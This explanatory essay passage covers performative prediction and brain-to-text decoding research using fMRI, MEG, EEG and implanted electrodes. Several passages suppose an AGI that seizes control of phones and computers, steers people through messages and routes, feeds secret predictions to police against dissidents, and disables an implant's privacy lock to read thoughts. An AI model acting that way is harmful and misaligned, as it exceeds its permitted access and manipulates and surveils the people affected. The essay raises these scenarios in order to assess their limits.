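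One person's yes-or-no choice may not meet the condition of continuity. If Nora is choosing between tea and coffee and always does the opposite of the forecast she hears, no definite public forecast can be right, however intelligent the forecaster. A probability forecast also fails if she chooses coffee whenever the stated chance of tea is at least 50%, and tea otherwise, because her reaction jumps at 50% and no number is correct. If she reacts gradually instead, by choosing tea with a probability of 100% minus the stated chance, a forecast of 50% is correct, but it doesn't indicate which drink she will choose.

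### Steering people and keeping predictions secret

Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose an app shows each user a forecast of the chance that they will order pizza tonight. The actual chance rises with the forecast, from 20% at a forecast of 0% to 80% at a forecast of 100%. A forecast of 50% is correct, because half the users then order pizza, and its average squared error is 0.25. If the app forecasts 100% for everyone, 80% of them order and the average squared error falls to 0.2. Exaggerating reduces the error because it makes people behave more alike. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a performatively stable prediction, meaning one that is optimal for the behavior it produces, can even be the worst one available, as the 50% forecast is here.

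*Performative Prediction*, a review of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), calls these two ways of getting better results "learning" and "steering". An AGI that controlled people's devices could steer people in many ways, such as by choosing which messages arrive, which routes a map suggests and which products appear first. Its predictions could become more accurate without it understanding anyone better. But steering works only to the extent that people respond to it, and in the pizza example one user in five still does something else.

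An AGI could avoid the problem of public forecasts by keeping its predictions secret. Neither MacKay's argument nor Nora's contrariness rules out a correct prediction that she never learns of and nobody acts on. The remaining obstacles are ordinary ones, such as missing data and events that have not happened yet.

Predictions are harder to keep secret once somebody acts on them. If police arrive at three secret meetings in a row, the dissidents will suspect that something is predicting their plans, and they may leave their phones at home or change how they choose a place. They could also toss a coin to decide between two cafés. A system predicting their choice before the toss would then be right only half the time, however much it knew about them.

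## Thoughts: reading language from brain activity

All the predictions so far were based on things people had done, said or written. A machine that could read thoughts directly might discover a plan that somebody had never mentioned or acted on.

"Reading thoughts" can mean guessing someone's state of mind from behaviour, as the studies of Facebook likes did. It can also mean using brain recordings to decode words that a person hears, types or tries to say. The claim about AGI requires a third kind, decoding private thoughts that the person does not want to share. Researchers have become fairly good at decoding words from willing volunteers, but nobody has yet shown that a machine can turn free, private thought into readable sentences.

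### Stories heard in a scanner

In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023), Tang, LeBel and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, to reconstruct stories that people were listening to. According to Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model*, three participants each spent 16 hours over 15 sessions lying still in the scanner, listening to podcasts and radio programmes.

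The blood flow that fMRI measures rises and falls over about ten seconds, and a storyteller says more than 20 words in that time. The scan therefore can't be translated word by word, and the decoder works by trial and error instead:

1. From the 16 hours of recordings, a program learns to predict the scan that a given stretch of words would produce in this person.
2. A language model proposes several ways in which the text so far might continue.
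3. The program predicts the scan for each proposal and compares it with the real one.
4. The decoder keeps the proposals that fit best, and the language model extends them.

This is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(words, given the scan) ∝ P(scan, given the words) × P(words)

The first factor on the right comes from the comparison with the scan, and the second, how likely the words were before anyone looked at the scan, comes from the language model. Suppose the language model gives "I'm going home" nine times the probability of "I'm going to the police", and the scan fits the second sentence four times better. The odds are still 9 to 4 in favour of "home", so the decoder gets it wrong if the person was thinking of the police. This kind of decoder does worst with surprising thoughts, unless the brain data are very clear.

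UT Austin News' *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023) reports that the decoded text closely matched the intended meaning about half the time. In the best-known example, one of the three participants heard "I don't have my driver's license yet" and the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". At the same point in the story, another participant's text mentioned a driving licence, but the third's was about someone who might be too unwell to walk home. Much of the story is about a woman who wants to smoke, yet the word "cigarette" does not appear in the first six minutes of any participant's decoded text. A reader with only the decoded text could not tell which parts were right, because the language model makes the wrong parts just as fluent.

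The participants also imagined telling one of five short stories, and the researchers could identify which one from the decoder's output, according to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023). But a decoder trained on one person could not decode another person's brain activity. Participants could defeat their own decoder by naming and imagining animals, or by telling themselves a different story, while the recorded story played.

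### Typed sentences

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that active brain cells produce and can follow changes within milliseconds. Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, recorded 35 volunteers with MEG, with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp, or with both. The volunteers memorised short Spanish sentences and typed them without seeing the result. Brain2Qwerty, the model the researchers developed at Meta, got 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG. The MEG error ranged from 19% for the best participant to 45% for the worst. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*, reports an average MEG error of 29% in the version that *Nature Neuroscience* published in 2026.

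The model's wrong letters were usually near the right ones on the keyboard, so it seems to rely mainly on signals for finger movements. An intruder who controlled the volunteer's computer could record the keystrokes without any errors. In one case the volunteer typed "EK BENEFUCUI SYOERA KIS RUESGIS" and the model produced the correct Spanish sentence. The language model inside Brain2Qwerty can correct typing errors much as a phone does, so this result may not come from reading the volunteer's intention.

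A decoder can also score well without using the brain signals, for example by guessing a word from its length. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) tested for this by replacing the MEG signals with artificial ones that kept the timing. Brain2Qwerty's accuracy, with every character given equal weight, fell from 34.9% to 6.8%, close to the 3.45% expected from guessing, so it does use the brain signals. Systems that decode single words did worse on this test, so their scores deserve more caution.

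*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026) describes a second version of Brain2Qwerty. Nine people typed 22,000 sentences during ten hours of recording each. That is about 2,400 sentences per person, ten times as many as in the first MEG study. Its average word error rate was 39%, and The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* gives 22% for the best participant. The word error rate is

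(wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words in the correct sentence

If someone thinks "I left my keys at the office" and the decoder outputs "I left the keys at office", one word is wrong and one is missing, so the word error rate is 2/7, or 29%.

A word error rate of 39% is better than it looks next to the first version's character error rate of 29%, because one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. If each letter were right 71% of the time, independently of the others, a five-letter word would be right only 18% of the time (0.71⁵).

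Better language models explain only part of the new result. *Myovox* (2026) reports that the second version's word error rate is 55% without a language model, 43% with a simple one and 39% with a large one. An AGI would know far more about language and could also use a person's messages to judge which words were likely. But the more a decoder relies on such knowledge, the more its output becomes a guess about what this kind of person would say, as the simulated people's answers are.

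### Inner speech from implanted electrodes

Electrodes inside the brain give much clearer signals than sensors outside the head. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey of the field, reports a word error rate of 5.10% for the best system on a shared test of attempted speech, in which a paralysed person tries to say the words aloud.

In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied whether such implants could also pick up words that people only imagine saying. Their four participants had lost most or all of their speech to a stroke or ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. Each had between two and six small groups of electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Participants imagined saying sentences the researchers gave them, and a computer decoded the sentences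 in real time.

| Possible words | Participants | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 14% to 33% |
| 125,000 | 2 | 26% to 54% |

The researchers then tested thoughts that nobody had told the participants to put into words. When one woman memorised a sequence of three arrows, her brain signals revealed their directions, probably because she was silently repeating words such as "up, right, up". When two participants counted coloured shapes, a decoder restricted to number words produced numbers that tended to rise as the count went on.

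Free thought was much harder to decode. The decoder produced more words when participants thought about something like a favourite film quote than when they tried to clear their minds, but the sentences were mostly gibberish. Kunz and colleagues could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought, though they expect that better recording technology might make this possible. They also point out that researchers disagree about how much people think in words. If a thought never takes the form of words, the motor cortex may not contain a sentence to decode.

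### Scenes without words

In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) avoided this problem by decoding the meaning of what people saw. Six people watched short videos in an fMRI scanner. A program learned to convert each person's brain activity into a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a video's caption. To describe a new video, the method started with a meaningless placeholder and changed words over 100 rounds, keeping the descriptions whose numbers best matched those decoded from brain activity.

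To measure accuracy, Horikawa checked whether a description matched the right video better than it matched 99 others. It did so about 50% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. When participants only recalled a video, accuracy was still nearly 40% for the best of them. The method worked almost as well without data from the brain's language areas, so it does not depend on people silently describing the scene.

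Picking the right video from 100 is much easier than describing an unknown thought. Participants recalled specific videos in response to written prompts, and the main results averaged five recordings for each video. Horikawa did not test daydreams or other spontaneous thoughts. The training captions left out emotions, so the descriptions rarely mention them. It is unclear whether the method would recognise an unusual scene, such as a man biting a dog, or replace it with a more common one. Horikawa calls the method an "interpretive interface" and warns against treating its output as a direct copy of what is in the mind.

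### Decoders for people they were not trained on

In 2023, a scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre cited the 16 hours of training as one reason not to worry about thought-reading scanners yet. That reason has become weaker. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* describes earlier work in which researchers transferred decoders from one person to another. They showed both people the same silent films and used the differences between their brain responses to convert one person's signals into the other's. The new person still has to watch the films in the scanner, but doesn't have to listen to hours of stories.

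Researchers are also training decoders on many people at once. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 723 people who read or listened to a total of five million words. More training data consistently improved the results. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026) announced a contest that includes people for whom the teams receive no training data. Its dataset contains about 80 hours of MEG recordings from one person and further recordings from 32 others.

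*MEG2text* (Yang and Duan, 2026), a report by the company Uploading, describes a system that uses this dataset to rank candidate words. The system placed the correct word in its top ten 64% of the time, about 17 percentage points more than an earlier system. Part of the gain came from applying a better decision rule to the same brain data. Current software therefore leaves some information unused, and an AGI could probably extract more. But choosing ten candidates for a word is far from producing a sentence, and the 64% figure comes from the company that built the system.

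Imagined words can also be decoded across people, though only barely so far. *Zero-Shot Imagined Speech Decoding via Imagined-to-Listened MEG Mapping* (2026) describes a system that identified single imagined words better than chance in people whose data it had not trained on. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) proposes collecting large amounts of data from people who read or listen, then adding a smaller set of recordings of inner monologue. If this works as it did for language models, long training for each person and small vocabularies may soon stop being serious limits. All of this work still requires a sensor on, in or around the head.

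### Why distance matters

The brain's magnetic field is about 10⁻¹³ tesla just outside the head. The Earth's is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ tesla, which is 500 million times stronger. MEG scanners can detect the brain's field because their detectors are extremely sensitive, sit a few centimetres from the brain, and are usually in magnetically shielded rooms.

The field also weakens rapidly with distance. The strength of a radio wave halves when the distance doubles, but the brain's field, once the sensor is well away from the head, falls to an eighth:

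B = B₀ × (d₀ ÷ d)³

Here B₀ is the field at a distance d₀ from the centre of the head, and B is the field at a greater distance d. The table starts with 10⁻¹³ tesla at 10 cm.

| Distance from the centre of the head | Brain's field | Compared with the Earth's |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 10⁻¹³ tesla | 500 million times weaker |
| 1 metre | 10⁻¹⁶ tesla | 500 billion times weaker |
| 10 metres | 10⁻¹⁹ tesla | 500 trillion times weaker |

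A very good detector has random noise of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ tesla in a one-second measurement, which is 30 times the brain's field at 1 metre. Averaging n repetitions reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so a person would have to repeat the same second of thought 900 times to make the signal as strong as the noise. At 10 metres, this would take 900 million repetitions, or more than 28 years. Close to the head, the field falls more slowly, roughly with the square of the distance, but even if it fell that slowly all the way to 1 metre, it would still be weaker than the detector's noise there.

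Real rooms are much noisier than this calculation assumes. Passing cars, lifts and power cables cause magnetic changes far larger than the brain's, and the detector would also pick up the brains of other people nearby. The differences between signals from different brain regions fade even faster than the overall field, with the fourth or fifth power of the distance. An AGI might design better detectors and remove some of the interference, but it could not recover details that are lost in the noise.

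The other methods don't work at a distance either. EEG needs electrodes on the scalp, and an fMRI scanner has to surround the head with a powerful magnet.

An AGI that controlled every phone and router would still have no recordings of their owners' brain activity, because these devices have no sensor that can record it. Many phones contain a magnetic compass, but the smallest change it can detect is typically around 10⁻⁷ tesla, about a million times the brain's magnetic field at the scalp. Researchers have used Wi-Fi signals to detect people's movements and breathing, which may show that someone is awake or agitated but not what they are thinking.

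### Headsets, earbuds and implants

This would change if people began to wear brain sensors. According to Jacobs in *Typing with your brain*, the start-up Sabi is developing a woollen hat with 70,000 to 100,000 EEG sensors that should turn inner speech into text at about 30 words per minute. The company says it has collected 100,000 hours of brain data from 100 volunteers, which would average 1,000 hours each, and plans to release the hat by the end of 2026. It is still unclear how well the hat works. The skull blurs electrical signals before they reach the scalp, so neighbouring sensors record much of the same information and each added sensor helps less. *Brain-CLIPLM* argues that EEG is better suited to recovering keywords than whole sentences.

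Earbuds and headphones have room for only a few electrodes, far from much of the brain. They may be able to detect drowsiness or loss of concentration, but nobody has shown that they can decode sentences of private thought. Even so, an AGI could combine these signals with a record of what was on the screen, and might learn which news story held someone's attention.

New Atlas' *This mind-reading beanie could make keyboards obsolete* reports that Sabi's hat would encrypt brain data before sending it to the company's servers. An intruder could still read the decoded text by breaking into the phone or computer where it appears, as with encrypted messages. The wearer could stop the recording by taking off the hat.

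People with implants can't do that. Very few people have implants that decode speech, and most of them are in clinical trials. The participants in the inner speech study had a cable running from the head to a computer. To keep private thoughts out of the output, Kunz and colleagues tested a lock designed to open only when the user imagines saying a keyword. It responded correctly 98.75% of the time. But the lock is part of the software, so an AGI that took control of the computer could switch it off and decode whatever the electrodes picked up. With the implants in that study, it would get words when the person was silently rehearsing them or counting, and mostly gibberish from other thoughts.
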